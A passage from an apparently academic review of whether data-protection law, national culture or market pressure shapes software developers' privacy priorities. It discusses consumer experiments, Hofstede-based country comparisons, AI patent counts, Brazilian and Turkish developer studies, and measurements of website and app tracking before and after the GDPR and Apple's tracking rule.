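Law could also influence developers indirectly, by changing what customers will buy. *Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products* (Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an April 2024 experiment with 890 people in the United States and 844 in Europe. The researchers described an imaginary AI product called Smart-Scan, which would read a user's emails to help them write better ones. They randomly varied whether the product was switched on by default, how much participants read about its privacy risks, and whether their data would be stored on servers in the EU, the United States or Hong Kong.

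Willingness to use Smart-Scan was 8 to 11 percentage points higher with servers in the EU than in Hong Kong. Neither the default setting nor the risk warnings had a clear effect. *Privacy concerns and willingness to adopt AI products* (Gutmann, Brandimarte and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on the same experiment, attributes the difference between locations to the EU's stricter legal protection of privacy.

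That is a reasonable interpretation, but participants may have cared about a server's location for reasons other than data protection law. Some may have distrusted the Hong Kong authorities or preferred to keep their data close to home. The researchers found a preference for servers in the participant's own jurisdiction, mainly among Americans. After they allowed for it, the EU still had a clear advantage over Hong Kong, but the United States no longer did. In a further test, they drew more attention to the legal protection in each place, and the results didn't change. If law was the reason for the difference, participants must already have had a rough idea of which places protect data well.

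If the researchers are right, strict law gives a company a commercial reason to protect privacy, because customers will share data they would otherwise withhold. The company's managers might then ask for deletion routines without mentioning a regulator. The engineers who build them would attribute the work to market demand, although the law had helped create that demand. The experiment supports only the first of these steps, and its evidence is limited to what people say they would use.

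### A trial of the claim itself

A direct test would randomise which engineers do the work that a law creates, then follow them long enough to see whether their priorities change. A company that must bring all its teams into line with a new privacy law by a fixed date would be well placed to run one. It can't exempt any team, but it may have too few reviewers to start with every team at once, so it could draw lots to decide which teams start a year early.

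The company should randomly assign teams to three groups, keeping each team together because colleagues talk to each other. In the first group, engineers would justify each field of personal data to a reviewer, who would tell them that the coming law requires this. The second group would go through the same review but be told it was company policy. The third would carry on as usual until the deadline. Comparing the second and third groups would show the effect of the review, and comparing the first and second would show whether the authority of law adds anything. Some engineers in the second group would guess the real reason for the review, which would shrink the difference between the first two groups.

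Asking everyone to rate principles from 1 to 5 would repeat the weakness of the managers' experiment. Better measures would follow the distinctions between noticing, prioritising and acting:

- For ethical salience, engineers would review a design document with several planted problems, some about privacy and some about fairness, without hearing that the exercise concerns ethics.
- For ethical priority, they would make choices in which protecting privacy has a price, such as a less accurate model or no way to test for bias against ethnic minorities.
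- For conduct, the researchers would check the teams' databases to see which fields they keep and for how long.

The researchers should also check whether any increase in care extends to anonymised records, which the law doesn't cover. A follow-up a year later, once some engineers have moved to teams with different managers, would show whether the change stayed with the engineers or depended on the job they were in.

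If employers decide what developers care about, the first two groups should change equally and revert under a less interested manager. If the law itself matters, the first group should change more and keep the change after moving teams. If developers complete the reviews but leave their databases unchanged, that would suggest symbolic compliance. The planted fairness problems would also show whether attention to privacy reduces attention to other principles.

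Such a trial would have to be large. If engineers were randomly assigned as individuals, it would need about 390 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is about what the managers' experiment found for privacy. Assigning whole teams would require more engineers, because teammates resemble each other and each extra member adds less information. With teams of eight and a modest correlation of 0.1 between teammates, each group would need about 670 engineers, or 84 teams. Three groups would need roughly 2,000 engineers, so all but the largest companies would have to run the trial jointly.

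Even then, the trial would miss any effect that a law had on all three groups alike. Engineers in every group would read the same headlines about fines and hear the same complaints from friends. If the GDPR changed developers' priorities mainly by changing what everyone around them considers acceptable, the trial would show no difference between the groups.

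## Comparisons that separate law from culture

If a law changes the priorities of every engineer in a country at once, researchers can see the effect only by comparing that country with others or with its own past. Comparing Europe with the United States can't separate the effect of law from that of culture. Europe has the GDPR, but if Whitman is right, it also has a centuries-old habit of treating privacy as a matter of dignity. When a German developer objects to reusing shoppers' messages and an American doesn't, either the law or the habit could be the reason.

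To separate the effects of law from those of culture, researchers need countries where the two don't always go together. They can measure both in many countries, or study places that imported European-style law without sharing Europe's history. However, the largest studies cover consumers, auditors and patents, and studies of developers are small.

### Nineteen countries, then thirty-eight

Studies of this kind usually measure culture with scores devised by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who surveyed IBM's staff around the world between 1968 and 1973. His original four scores cover individualism, power distance (how far people accept large inequalities of power), uncertainty avoidance (how much they dislike ambiguity and want clear rules) and masculinity (how much they value achievement over caring for others). Everyone in a country gets the same scores, whatever their region,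 age or job.

Milberg, Smith and Burke (2000), in *Information Privacy*, tested how these values, people's privacy concerns, national regulation and companies' management of personal data were related in 19 countries. Their respondents were auditors, who, like developers, mostly deal with other people's privacy at work rather than their own.

Milberg and colleagues found that a country's values and its people's concerns both affected how it regulated privacy. Companies managed personal data more tightly where governments were more involved. This fits Smith's earlier study of American companies, and the researchers conclude that firms tend to wait for an outside threat before writing a coherent policy.

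On this account, culture shapes law and law shapes companies, so each explanation is right about a different link. But the researchers assumed the direction of each link, and a one-off survey can't rule out that strict laws had made people more concerned about privacy.

*International Differences in Information Privacy Concerns* (Bellman, Johnson and colleagues, 2004) examines more directly whether national differences in concern follow culture, experience of the internet or regulation. In 1998 and 1999, 534 internet users in 38 countries, recruited through emails and banner adverts, rated 15 statements from 1 to 7. The statements covered whether websites collect too much data, reuse it for other purposes, let the wrong people see it or record it incorrectly. The first two worries correspond closely to data minimisation and purpose limitation in the GDPR.

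The table shows some of the averages, adjusted for culture, internet experience, age and other differences.

| Privacy law | Countries | People | Overall concern | Concern about reuse | Wish for more regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 25 | 5.75 | 6.30 | 4.85 |
| Separate laws for some sectors | 2 | 199 | 5.44 | 5.99 | 3.36 |
| One general law | 22 | 310 | 5.73 | 6.45 | 5.17 |

Several of the culture scores predicted people's answers before the model included regulation. Once it did, their effects nearly vanished, and only uncertainty avoidance remained statistically significant. Bellman and colleagues interpret this to mean that values shape laws, which in turn shape concerns. People with more internet experience were slightly less concerned (5.60 against 5.70).

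These groups are badly suited to separating law from culture, although the result appears to favour law. The only two countries with sector-by-sector laws were the United States and Japan, and at least 195 of the 199 people in that group were American, since the paper analyses an American sample of that size. The variable meant to measure law therefore nearly measures whether someone is American, and it will pick up anything else distinctive about Americans. As a result, the study largely repeats the Europe–US comparison it was meant to go beyond.

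The group without privacy laws is also tiny, with fewer than two people per country. Everyone in a country has the same law and culture scores, so the study has at most 38 separate observations of each, although its tests treat all 534 people as separate observations.

Neither law nor culture had a significant effect on overall concern. Law had its largest effect on the desire for more regulation, which was much weaker among Americans than among people who already lived under a general law. People may want more regulation because they are used to it, or countries may regulate more because their citizens ask for it.

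People without any privacy law were, with good reason, more worried about the security of online transactions than people with one. Consumers' concern may therefore be a poor guide to developers' priorities, because an effective law could make consumers worry less about privacy while making developers think about it more.

One result bears on what the GDPR requires. When the researchers compared 195 Americans with 140 similar people from other countries, the two groups differed very little on whether websites collect too much data (5.22 against 5.36) but clearly on reuse (6.01 against 6.50). Both groups worried most about reuse and least about errors. Reuse is the issue facing the team with the reply-drafting model, and people outside the United States were already stricter about it twenty years before the GDPR applied. But many of them lived under the 1995 directive or national privacy laws,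 so the difference can't be attributed to culture alone.

The two studies' findings on culture also differ. Bellman and colleagues found that three of the four Hofstede scores had the opposite effect to the one Milberg and colleagues reported. More individualist countries were less concerned about privacy in one study and more concerned in the other. When Bellman and colleagues applied the earlier study's method to their own data, some of their results changed too. Individualism and power distance overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate statistically. If the direction of a cultural effect depends on who answers and which method the researchers pick, it is weak support for claims about developers.

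Better evidence might have come from Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Hofstede's scores put all three close to the United States on individualism, and Bellman and colleagues say they adopted new privacy rules expressly to keep trading with the EU. The EU therefore partly shaped their laws but not their culture. If Canadians answered like Germans, that would point to law, and if they answered like Americans, to culture. The paper doesn't report this comparison. It also puts Canada and Australia in the general-law group despite describing their law as sector-specific "until recently", so people there may not have lived under general laws long enough for any effect to show.

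### The same law in different cultures

A comparison over time avoids some of these problems. Culture changes slowly, so it can't easily explain why one group of countries suddenly diverges from another. *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) uses this approach to study how the GDPR affected AI inventions. It covers 559,962 AI patents at the US patent office from 48 countries between 2000 and 2019.

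The study compared EU members with countries that had weaker privacy laws. It left out Argentina, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Switzerland, whose laws were about as strict as the GDPR. Its method, difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. If AI patents tripled outside the EU over some period but only doubled inside it, the researchers would attribute the shortfall to the law, provided that the two groups had followed parallel trends beforehand and nothing else had affected only one of them.

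That exclusion makes sense for measuring the GDPR's effects, but it leaves out cases like a strict law in Japan or South Korea, which would help separate law from culture.

After 2011, EU countries produced about 10% fewer AI patents than the comparison suggests they otherwise would have. The EU didn't adopt the GDPR until 2016, but Yoon and colleagues chose 2011 because the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU watchdog, set out a comprehensive approach to reforming the old rules that year. They argue that inventors respond to announcements instead of waiting for a law to apply.

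Probably few machine-learning engineers changed their plans because of a watchdog's opinion in 2011. The eurozone debt crisis was happening around the same time. The analysis controls for economic growth, but a crisis could also cut research budgets or send engineers abroad. Soon afterwards, deep learning took off, with American companies in the lead. The two groups followed similar trends from 2003 to 2010, which suggests that the gap did open later, but not that the GDPR caused it. The result also holds if the starting year is 2016 or 2018, but this adds little evidence for the GDPR's effect, because a gap that opened in 2012 for some other reason would still be there in 2018.

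The study also tested whether the effect depended on culture, using the original four Hofstede scores and two later ones.

| Higher score on | Roughly what it means | Estimated fall in AI patents |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | People put their own interests before the group's | Smaller |
| Masculinity | People prize success over care | Smaller |
| Indulgence | People feel free to enjoy themselves | Smaller |
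| Uncertainty avoidance | People want clear rules | Larger |
| Power distance | People accept authority | Larger |
| Long-term orientation | People value thrift and persistence | Larger |

The researchers had predicted all six. They reasoned that people in rule-following societies comply more strictly, while people in individualist ones look for ways around the law. If they're right, the effects of law and culture can't be fully separated, because culture determines how much a law accomplishes. For example, a Danish team and a Romanian team could do different amounts to comply with the same article of the GDPR.

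The six results are less independent than they look. In a footnote, Yoon and colleagues cite work suggesting that the scores can be reduced to three, with individualism and power distance as opposite ends of one scale, and long-term orientation and indulgence as ends of another. Rich countries also tend to be individualist and to have low power distance, but the model lets the effect of the GDPR vary with culture and not with income. Perhaps the law was simply a greater burden for inventors in poorer EU countries, who had less money for lawyers.

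The paper also reports that EU countries with low indulgence produced 103% fewer patents, which is impossible. The model uses a logarithmic scale, so its coefficient of −1.029 corresponds to 64% fewer patents, for a hypothetical country that scores zero. The advice at the end lists Denmark under both high and low masculinity, and Portugal under both high and low uncertainty avoidance. Results like these are a poor basis for predicting how developers in any particular country will react.

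A fall in patents doesn't show why inventors filed fewer. They may have come to think that some uses of data are wrong, or found the paperwork too expensive. Changes in what they invented are more informative. VoxEU's *Redirecting AI* (2025) summarises a study of patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. After the GDPR, applicants with more exposure to EU markets filed more patents for AI that needs less data and fewer for AI that needs a lot. Firms based in the EU drove the shift.

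This is evidence that firms changed their conduct, and exposure to the EU market measures the law's reach better than location does. But EU-based firms responded most, so the evidence doesn't rule out that culture contributed. Firms that sell mainly in Europe also have the strongest commercial reason to change.

### Developers under borrowed laws

Brazil passed a general data protection law, the LGPD, in 2018, and most of it took effect in September 2020. It shares much of the GDPR's structure and many of its principles. If law shapes priorities, Brazilian developers should by now resemble European ones.

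For *Data Privacy in Software Practice* (2025), Matos, Patrício and colleagues surveyed software and information security workers in Brazil between June and November 2024, recruiting them through LinkedIn, WhatsApp, email and the participants' own contacts. They received 122 responses and kept the 88 from people who had worked with privacy themselves or whose team had. The rest, more than a quarter, had no such experience four years after the law took effect. Excluding them makes sense for studying how people use privacy techniques, but it means we can't use the survey to judge how salient privacy is to Brazilian developers in general.

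The 88 developers were asked about 13 ways of protecting privacy, such as encryption, anonymisation and collecting less data. Encryption was widely used and scored 94% of the maximum for importance, with more weight given to senior and highly educated respondents. The developers said it was easy to let users turn off data collection, but this option was not common.

The contrast makes commercial sense, because a company keeps all its data when it adds encryption but loses some whenever someone uses an off switch. Matos and colleagues describe privacy as a subset of security, while the LGPD does nearly the reverse by listing security as one of ten principles for handling personal data.

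Developers in Brazil don't seem to understand privacy quite as European law intends. Prybylo and colleagues found much the same narrow view of privacy among developers in the United States and Europe, so the cause can't be that Brazil imported the law's text without the European tradition behind it. A likelier explanation is that developers everywhere understand privacy through the tools they already have.

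The Brazilian survey has better evidence for the influence of employers. Respondents whose organisations had no dedicated privacy team reported lower priority for privacy and less investment in tools, even where the organisation recognised that privacy matters. All respondents worked in Brazil under the LGPD, so neither the law nor national culture explains the difference by itself. However, organisations that care more about privacy may be more likely to set up teams, and some of the difference may come from the size of the organisation.

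*The perspective of Brazilian software developers on data privacy* (Peixoto, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 13 practitioners at six companies. It identifies nine personal, five behavioural and seven external factors that influence decisions about privacy. With so many factors and only 13 people, the study cannot show how much of the influence comes from law, but it suggests that any single-cause explanation is too simple.

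Studying public bodies can show the effect of law with less market pressure, since a state university won't lose students to a competitor with better data practices. *Privacy by Design Maturity in Software Development* (2026) looks at IT staff in Brazil's federal universities and institutes, and reports that these organisations still struggle to turn the law's requirements into engineering practice. The reason could be symbolic compliance, where an organisation only appears to follow the law, but it could equally be a shortage of staff and money.

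Brazil's LGPD lists non-discrimination among its ten principles, whereas the GDPR's list has only a general requirement to process data fairly. This difference offers another way to test whether developers learn their priorities from data protection law. If they do, developers trained on the LGPD should rank fairness between groups closer to privacy than European developers do. None of these Brazilian studies compares the two principles.

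Turkey could provide another useful case. It has had a general data protection law since 2016, and Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, notes that amendments in 2024 brought the law closer to the EU model by changing the rules on sensitive data and on transfers abroad. Before those amendments, Keküllüoğlu and Acar (2022), in *We are a startup to the core*, interviewed people at Turkish software start-ups about security and privacy, because most of what researchers believed about developers came from the United States, the UK and the rest of Europe. Start-ups are a hard test of a law's influence, since they have few lawyers and tight deadlines. Asking Turkish start-ups the same questions now and comparing the answers would show whether the stricter law had changed anything, because the country's culture has had little time to change.

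The only similar evidence from South Africa comes from a handful of respondents in Prybylo and colleagues' survey. Kenya and Nigeria also have general data protection laws. Larger studies of developers there would be valuable, because European culture is a poor explanation for any concern about privacy that appeared after those laws did.

### Customs that are also laws

Another difficulty with cultural explanations is that many customs have a statute behind them. German law gives works councils, which represent a company's employees, a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A developer in Stuttgart who shows new staff-scheduling software to the council before launch might call this how things work in Germany. An interviewer could accurately record this habit as culture, but it might not last long without the law.

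In Norway, the custom of involving workers in the design of computer systems came before the law. In the early 1970s, computer scientists began working with the metalworkers' union so that workers could influence the systems they would have to use. A 1977 law on working conditions then gave employees a right to take part in planning such systems. A Norwegian developer today who thinks it wrong to build software without consulting its users could have got that belief from the union movement, the law or a university course that taught both.

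China is an important case for the opposite reason, because people often assume that its developers care less about privacy because of their culture. Its Personal Information Protection Law, which shares many of the GDPR's principles, took effect in November 2021. If interviews from before then showed Chinese developers giving privacy a lower priority than American developers did, the cause could be weaker law or culture. The same result in later interviews would count against the idea that law sets priorities, since China, unlike the United States, would have a general privacy statute. It wouldn't prove the cultural explanation, because a law that restrains companies much more than the state may affect developers' priorities differently from the GDPR. Researchers have hardly studied this, since few of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed include anyone in Asia.

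Official statements of principle cover more of the world. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) analysed 100 sets of AI principles from 29 countries on six continents, including China, Japan, Colombia and South Africa. Privacy was one of the eleven principles most widely shared across countries, along with fairness, safety and transparency, which was mentioned most often.

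Governments, institutes and companies write such documents, which are weak evidence of what engineers do. The sets date from 2016 to 2022, so European law may have influenced some of them, and nearly a third of the principles counted came from the United States. Still, the documents make it harder to treat concern for privacy as distinctively European. If privacy ranks high in countries with such different histories, European culture explains this no better than the GDPR does.

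Culture may have more to do with what people mean by "privacy". In one of the documents, the think tank Research ICT Africa calls for protecting "individual and collective privacy rights" when data crosses borders. The GDPR protects individuals and doesn't recognise privacy that belongs to a community. Suppose the shop-software company removed every shopper's name and then used the messages to work out which neighbourhoods return the most goods. A developer trained on the GDPR might think removing the names had solved the privacy problem, while one who thinks of privacy as partly collective might see a new problem in the analysis of neighbourhoods.

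### Whether law can change culture

Studies that use Hofstede scores can't show whether law changes culture over time, because they treat culture as fixed. Yoon and colleagues use the same score for a country in 2000 and in 2019. If the GDPR changed people's values in between, that change would either appear in their results as an effect of law or not appear.

Some evidence concerns the culture of companies, which can change much faster than a nation's. *Privacy in ERP Systems* (2026), a study of the software that companies use to run their accounts, payroll and stock, summarises earlier research which found that a company's privacy culture influences what its developers believe, and that the GDPR improved both this culture and developers' behaviour. It also cites a study of Danish companies in which the GDPR gave an important push towards better ways of collecting and protecting data, though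 both managers and developers still needed to know more about privacy.

Law most plausibly becomes culture when new developers pick up habits from their colleagues. They join a company where people already ask why a project needs three years of messages, and they learn to ask too, without anyone mentioning the regulation that started the habit. After enough staff turnover, developers would cite only company values when interviewed. The British developers who credit company policy may be an early sign of this. But practices inside companies would also improve if employers had merely tightened their procedures, and in that case the improvement would fade if the law were weakened.

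Repeating the survey by Bellman and colleagues could help answer the question for whole countries. Brazil, China and Turkey were all in its group without privacy laws in 1998 and 1999, and all three now have such laws. A new survey could ask the same 15 questions there and in countries that still have no general privacy law, with a few hundred people in each country instead of one or two. It should include developers as well as consumers, and compare people who started work before the law with people who started after it. If concern about reuse rose only where the law changed, and rose most among developers who had never worked without it, it would be hard to argue that culture alone is responsible.

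## Websites, apps and code before and after the GDPR

Most of the evidence so far consists of what people told researchers. Anyone can download websites and apps and check which companies they send data to, so this evidence doesn't depend on how developers describe their work to an interviewer. It also shows how companies treated real users' data, unlike the patents that Yoon and colleagues counted.

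These studies mostly compare conduct before and after 25 May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply. Suppose the shop-software company's website sent visitors' data to 15 outside firms in April 2018 and to 13 in June. The law might have caused the drop, but so might a redesign of the site or the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

Researchers can deal with this by following many sites for a long time and looking for a sudden change when the law took effect. They can also compare sites that the law covers with sites that it doesn't. The second method is harder with the GDPR because companies outside the EU may follow it too. If they do, the comparison group also changes, and the law's effect looks smaller than it was. This spillover distorts estimates of what the GDPR did in Europe, but it is also the *de facto* Brussels effect that researchers want to measure when they study the law's reach beyond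 Europe.

Developers' conduct is still an imperfect guide to their priorities. Trackers, software that collects data about people across different sites or apps, often bring in advertising money, so a company that removes one often gives up revenue for privacy. But the code doesn't show whether an engineer removed the tracker out of conviction or because the legal department required it. These studies also can't show whether anyone puts privacy above fairness, because the choice here is between privacy and revenue.

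### A short dip on the web

A web page usually loads material such as adverts, videos and visitor-counting tools from other companies' servers. Each request to an outside server can carry data about the visitor. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) tracked these requests on 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, mostly at two-week intervals. The average site contacted 15.6 outside domains, 6.7 of which responded with a cookie, a small file that lets a domain recognise the same device later.

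The researchers sorted the sites by where the owner was based and where the audience was. The GDPR covers every combination except a foreign site with a foreign audience. The table shows the immediate change in May 2018, after allowing for the existing trend.

| Website's location | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains contacted | Domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
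| EU | Elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Elsewhere | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

This pattern is hard to explain without the GDPR. Culture doesn't change in two weeks, and the drop was largest where both the site and its audience were European. The Cambridge Analytica scandal can't explain most of the drop either. Requests to Facebook's servers had begun to fall in most groups after the scandal broke in March, but they fell much more sharply in late May. Peukert and colleagues still avoid a strong causal claim because they had no group of websites that was clearly unaffected by the GDPR.

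A separate EU directive had required consent for cookies since 2009, but websites cut back only when the GDPR brought a stricter definition of consent and much larger fines. This timing suggests that the stricter definition and the fines mattered, and that learning the principle was not enough.

The 7.6% drop was small, though, at roughly one outside domain per site, and it was brief. Total requests began growing again almost at once. By mid-November 2018, foreign sites with European audiences were back to where they had been just before the law applied, and foreign sites with foreign audiences were well above that level. Cookies stayed down for longer in the three groups that the GDPR covers, but in the fourth they had returned to their earlier level by October.

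Cookie use then fell again in all four groups. In September, Apple had released a version of Safari that blocked many tracking cookies, and Firefox followed in October. The researchers' data didn't come from either browser, so their blocking alone doesn't explain the second fall. Peukert and colleagues tentatively suggest that websites or their suppliers were adapting to the browser makers' new rules.

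Other studies of the web mostly found the same dip and recovery. *Innovation and the GDPR* (Martin and von Grafenstein, 2026), a review of the economic research, concludes that web tracking fell sharply after May 2018 and largely recovered within 6 to 18 months. In one study it describes, European websites' use of outside technology fell by about 15% and had nearly recovered by the end of the year, although advertising technology stayed about 6% lower. In another, European news sites served European visitors about 87 cookies from other companies just before the law applied and 32 just after, but the number later rose to 58.

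The recovery could have been lawful, because the GDPR allows tracking if the visitor consents. A site could have removed its trackers in May, built a consent banner over the summer and restored the trackers in the autumn. Three of the five web-technology firms that gained the most market share after the GDPR specialised in data security or consent.

But Martin and von Grafenstein point out that companies commonly design these banners to nudge people into agreeing to as much data collection as possible, which goes against the spirit of the law and arguably its wording. Estimates of how many people refuse range from about 5% to 15%. If these sites' developers had come to put privacy first, and had been free to act on it, we would expect more of them to leave out trackers that their sites had already run without for a few months.

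Less popular websites made most of the cuts. The world's thousand most visited sites seem to have changed less, although only 599 of them were in the sample and the estimates are imprecise. Small firms without lawyers may have deleted whatever they couldn't explain, while large firms had advice on what they could keep. If so, the dip reflects legal uncertainty more than concern for visitors.

### The apps that stayed and the apps that left

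Phone apps show even less change. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) compared nearly a million Android apps from 2017 with about a million from early 2020. All came from the British version of Google's app store, and the UK was still bound by EU law at both times. The researchers searched each app's code for the web addresses of known tracking companies.

The median app contained addresses belonging to five tracking companies in both 2017 and 2020. The share of apps with at least one tracker rose from 88% to 91%. Children's apps improved from a median of six companies to five, while education and music apps got slightly worse.

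This method may have missed some improvement, because a tracker in an app's code doesn't always run. An app that waits for the user's consent can look the same as one that starts tracking immediately. However, related work by some of the same researchers found that few Android apps asked for the consent they legally needed. Developers may also have had little control over tracking. Tracking companies supply their software as ready-made libraries, and developers usually can't inspect the code or influence its design.

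The two samples also consist mostly of different apps, since only 33.9% of the apps from 2017 were still in the store in 2020. Much of the research on developers has this problem. The median could have stayed at five trackers while surviving apps removed some and new apps arrived with more. Kollnig and colleagues say their study can't establish what the GDPR caused.

The average across apps can also change because apps enter or leave the market, even if no individual app changes. This is called the composition effect. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest example, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by almost half.

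Apps were more likely to disappear if they asked for permissions that can compromise privacy, such as access to a user's location or contacts. Of the apps that asked for at least one such permission, 29.7% left within a quarter of the law taking effect, compared with 15.6% of the others.

If a store had 1,000 apps, half of which asked for a sensitive permission, and apps left at those two rates, about 352 of the intrusive apps and 422 of the others would remain. The intrusive share would fall from 50% to about 45% without anyone editing an app. A researcher who saw only those two percentages might conclude that developers had started to take privacy more seriously.

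Something similar could happen in a survey of developers. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. One respondent wrote, "Removed several small apps completely in order to minimize the risk". The researchers couldn't reach anyone who had left the business altogether. If those who left had cared less about privacy than those who stayed, average concern among app developers would have risen without anyone changing their mind.

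Researchers disagree about why so many apps disappeared. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, argue that Janßen and colleagues mostly measured Google's own removal of low-quality apps. Against this, Janßen and colleagues say that Google's main privacy crackdowns came well before or well after May 2018, and that the number of new apps fell in Apple's store too. Martin and von Grafenstein side with Kollnig and Binns, noting that apps didn't leave Apple's store in the same way and that Europe accounted for less than 18% of app revenue in Google's store.

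Comparing countries doesn't show whether apps left the store because of the GDPR or because of a clean-up by Google. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store. In six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Russia, the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues take this to mean that the GDPR affected developers everywhere, but a worldwide clean-up would produce the same numbers. Kollnig and Binns point out that separating the two explanations would require data that only Google has.

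Removing apps changes the average of those that remain in the same way, whoever removed them. The cause of the removals matters only for deciding whether to credit the GDPR with the cleaner average.

### Apple's rule and the EU's

App store rules are a form of market pressure, even though they read like laws, and they can change developers' conduct without legislation. Apple can't fine a developer, but it can refuse to distribute an app. For many small companies, that is a more immediate threat than a regulator who may never hear of them.

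Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. If a user refuses, the app cannot access the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps. Apple also began requiring developers to publish a label listing the data each app collects.

*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared two versions of each of 1,759 apps from the British store, one from before the new rules and one from October 2021. Following the same apps removes most of the composition effect, although the sample leaves out apps that had disappeared or had not been updated. The table gives the main results.

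| What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that sent out the advertising identifier | 26.0% | 0% |
| Apps with at least one tracking library | 86.4% | 87.5% |
| Average number of tracking libraries per app | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Average number of tracking domains contacted before the user did anything | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Apps with Facebook's library that delayed sending it data | 6.7% | 12.5% |

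We can learn almost nothing about developers from the fall from 26% to zero, because the researchers set the phone to refuse all tracking for the second test. A phone with that setting supplies only zeros in place of the identifier, so the result would have been the same whether or not developers wanted to track people.

The measures in the other rows depend more on developers' decisions, and they barely changed. Even the rise in domains contacted may mostly reflect Google reorganising its own services. The share of apps using the more cautious Facebook setting nearly doubled but stayed small. About a quarter of the updated apps declared that they might ask for permission to track, close to the share that had previously sent out the identifier. Few developers, then, seem to have given up on tracking before users refused it.

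Nine apps got around the rule by obtaining a shared identifier from the servers of Umeng, a company owned by Alibaba. The identifier let them recognise the same user in different apps, in breach of Apple's policy. The labels were often wrong too. Of the apps that claimed to collect no data, 80% contained a tracking library. Their developers may not have known what the libraries collected, but the result resembles symbolic compliance, this time with a private company's rule.

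Kollnig and colleagues find it worrying that a few changes by Apple seem to have done more for data protection in apps than years of work by regulators. That seems right for the advertising identifier. But the share of iPhone apps containing tracking software rose by about one percentage point after Apple's rule, a result similar to the three-point rise in the earlier Android study.

The two studies also don't provide a fair comparison between a platform and a law. The Android study compared largely different apps over two and a half years. The iPhone apps were already subject to the GDPR when Apple acted, so that study measures what Apple's rule added to the law. The researchers say that laws such as the GDPR were part of the reason platforms introduced stronger privacy measures, so some of Apple's effect may be an indirect effect of regulation.

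Apple succeeded where it left developers no choice. A regulator could learn from that, but it is odd support for the idea that markets shape ethical priorities. A developer who did learn about privacy from Apple would learn Apple's version of it, in which tracking covers combining data from different companies but largely exempts what a single company does with its own data, including Apple's advertising business. The GDPR's purpose limitation requires the shop-software company to justify training a model on its own customers' messages, while Apple's definition of tracking would not prompt the company's developers to ask whether they should.

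### How far the changes reached

The 2.2% drop among foreign websites with foreign audiences is some of the most direct evidence for a *de facto* Brussels effect. The GDPR didn't apply to these sites, but they cut their use of outside services in the same weeks as the other sites.

Some owners of sites classed as non-European may have thought the law applied to them. Peukert and colleagues counted a site's audience as European if the site had a European web address, used an EU language other than English, or appeared in a ranking of popular sites for an EU country. Those rankings were incomplete, so an American site in English with a modest European readership could easily have ended up in the non-European group. It was also unclear to the owners of such sites whether they were "targeting" Europeans. If they removed trackers for fear of a European fine, they were obeying the law as a precaution,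 which does not count as a *de facto* effect.

Suppliers could also have caused part of the drop. If an advertising service stops passing data to one of its partners, the number of outside domains may fall on thousands of sites without their developers changing any code.

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) used data on 294 publishers to test for spillovers, comparing different combinations of users and publishers. It found that the GDPR mainly affected the trackers that EU users encountered on EU publishers' sites, with a weaker effect in the other comparisons. But with so few publishers and only one month of data from before the law, the test would probably have missed a change as small as 2%.

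The strongest evidence against a wide Brussels effect may come from the European news sites. Martin and von Grafenstein report that the number of cookies fell from 87 to 32 for European visitors, but soon exceeded its earlier level for visitors from elsewhere. The publishers were evidently able to set cookies differently for the two groups, which Bradford had warned better technology might make possible.

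Privacy policies provide similar evidence. In *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), the legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter examined the policies of online services and found that companies had extended few of the GDPR's terms to users in the United States. A company can limit these terms to EU users very cheaply, by adding a section to its policy headed "For residents of the European Union".

Requests for personal data gave a different result. The GDPR entitles people to a copy of the data that a company holds about them. *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests* (2021), by Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues, found that companies had also become better at answering such requests from Canadians, whom the GDPR doesn't generally protect, and attributes this to the Brussels effect. But Canadian law already gave people a right to see their data, so European fines may have pushed companies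 to comply with existing Canadian law.

These findings fit together if we apply Bradford's idea of non-divisibility to each part of a company's work instead of to the company as a whole. Adding a separate paragraph for Europeans to a privacy policy costs almost nothing, and software can check a visitor's location before setting a cookie. Access requests are harder to limit to Europeans because answering one means finding a person's data in every database. Once engineers have built a tool for that, refusing to use it for Canadians saves little money and creates disputes with customers.

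This affects which developers outside Europe the GDPR could influence. At the shop-software company, an engineer in Toronto who builds the tool for finding and exporting a shopper's messages has to learn where those messages are and why the company kept them. Her colleague who maintains the American version of the website may never notice the GDPR, because a line of code sends European visitors elsewhere. A survey comparing Canadian developers with European developers would average her answers with her colleague's.

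### What developers wrote

Li, Louie and colleagues (2021), in *How Developers Talk About Personal Data and What It Means for User Privacy*, read 207 discussions about personal data on Reddit's forum for Android developers. The developers rarely mentioned privacy while working out how to build a particular feature, but they discussed it at length when an outside change forced them to, such as a new law, a new Android restriction or new app store rules.

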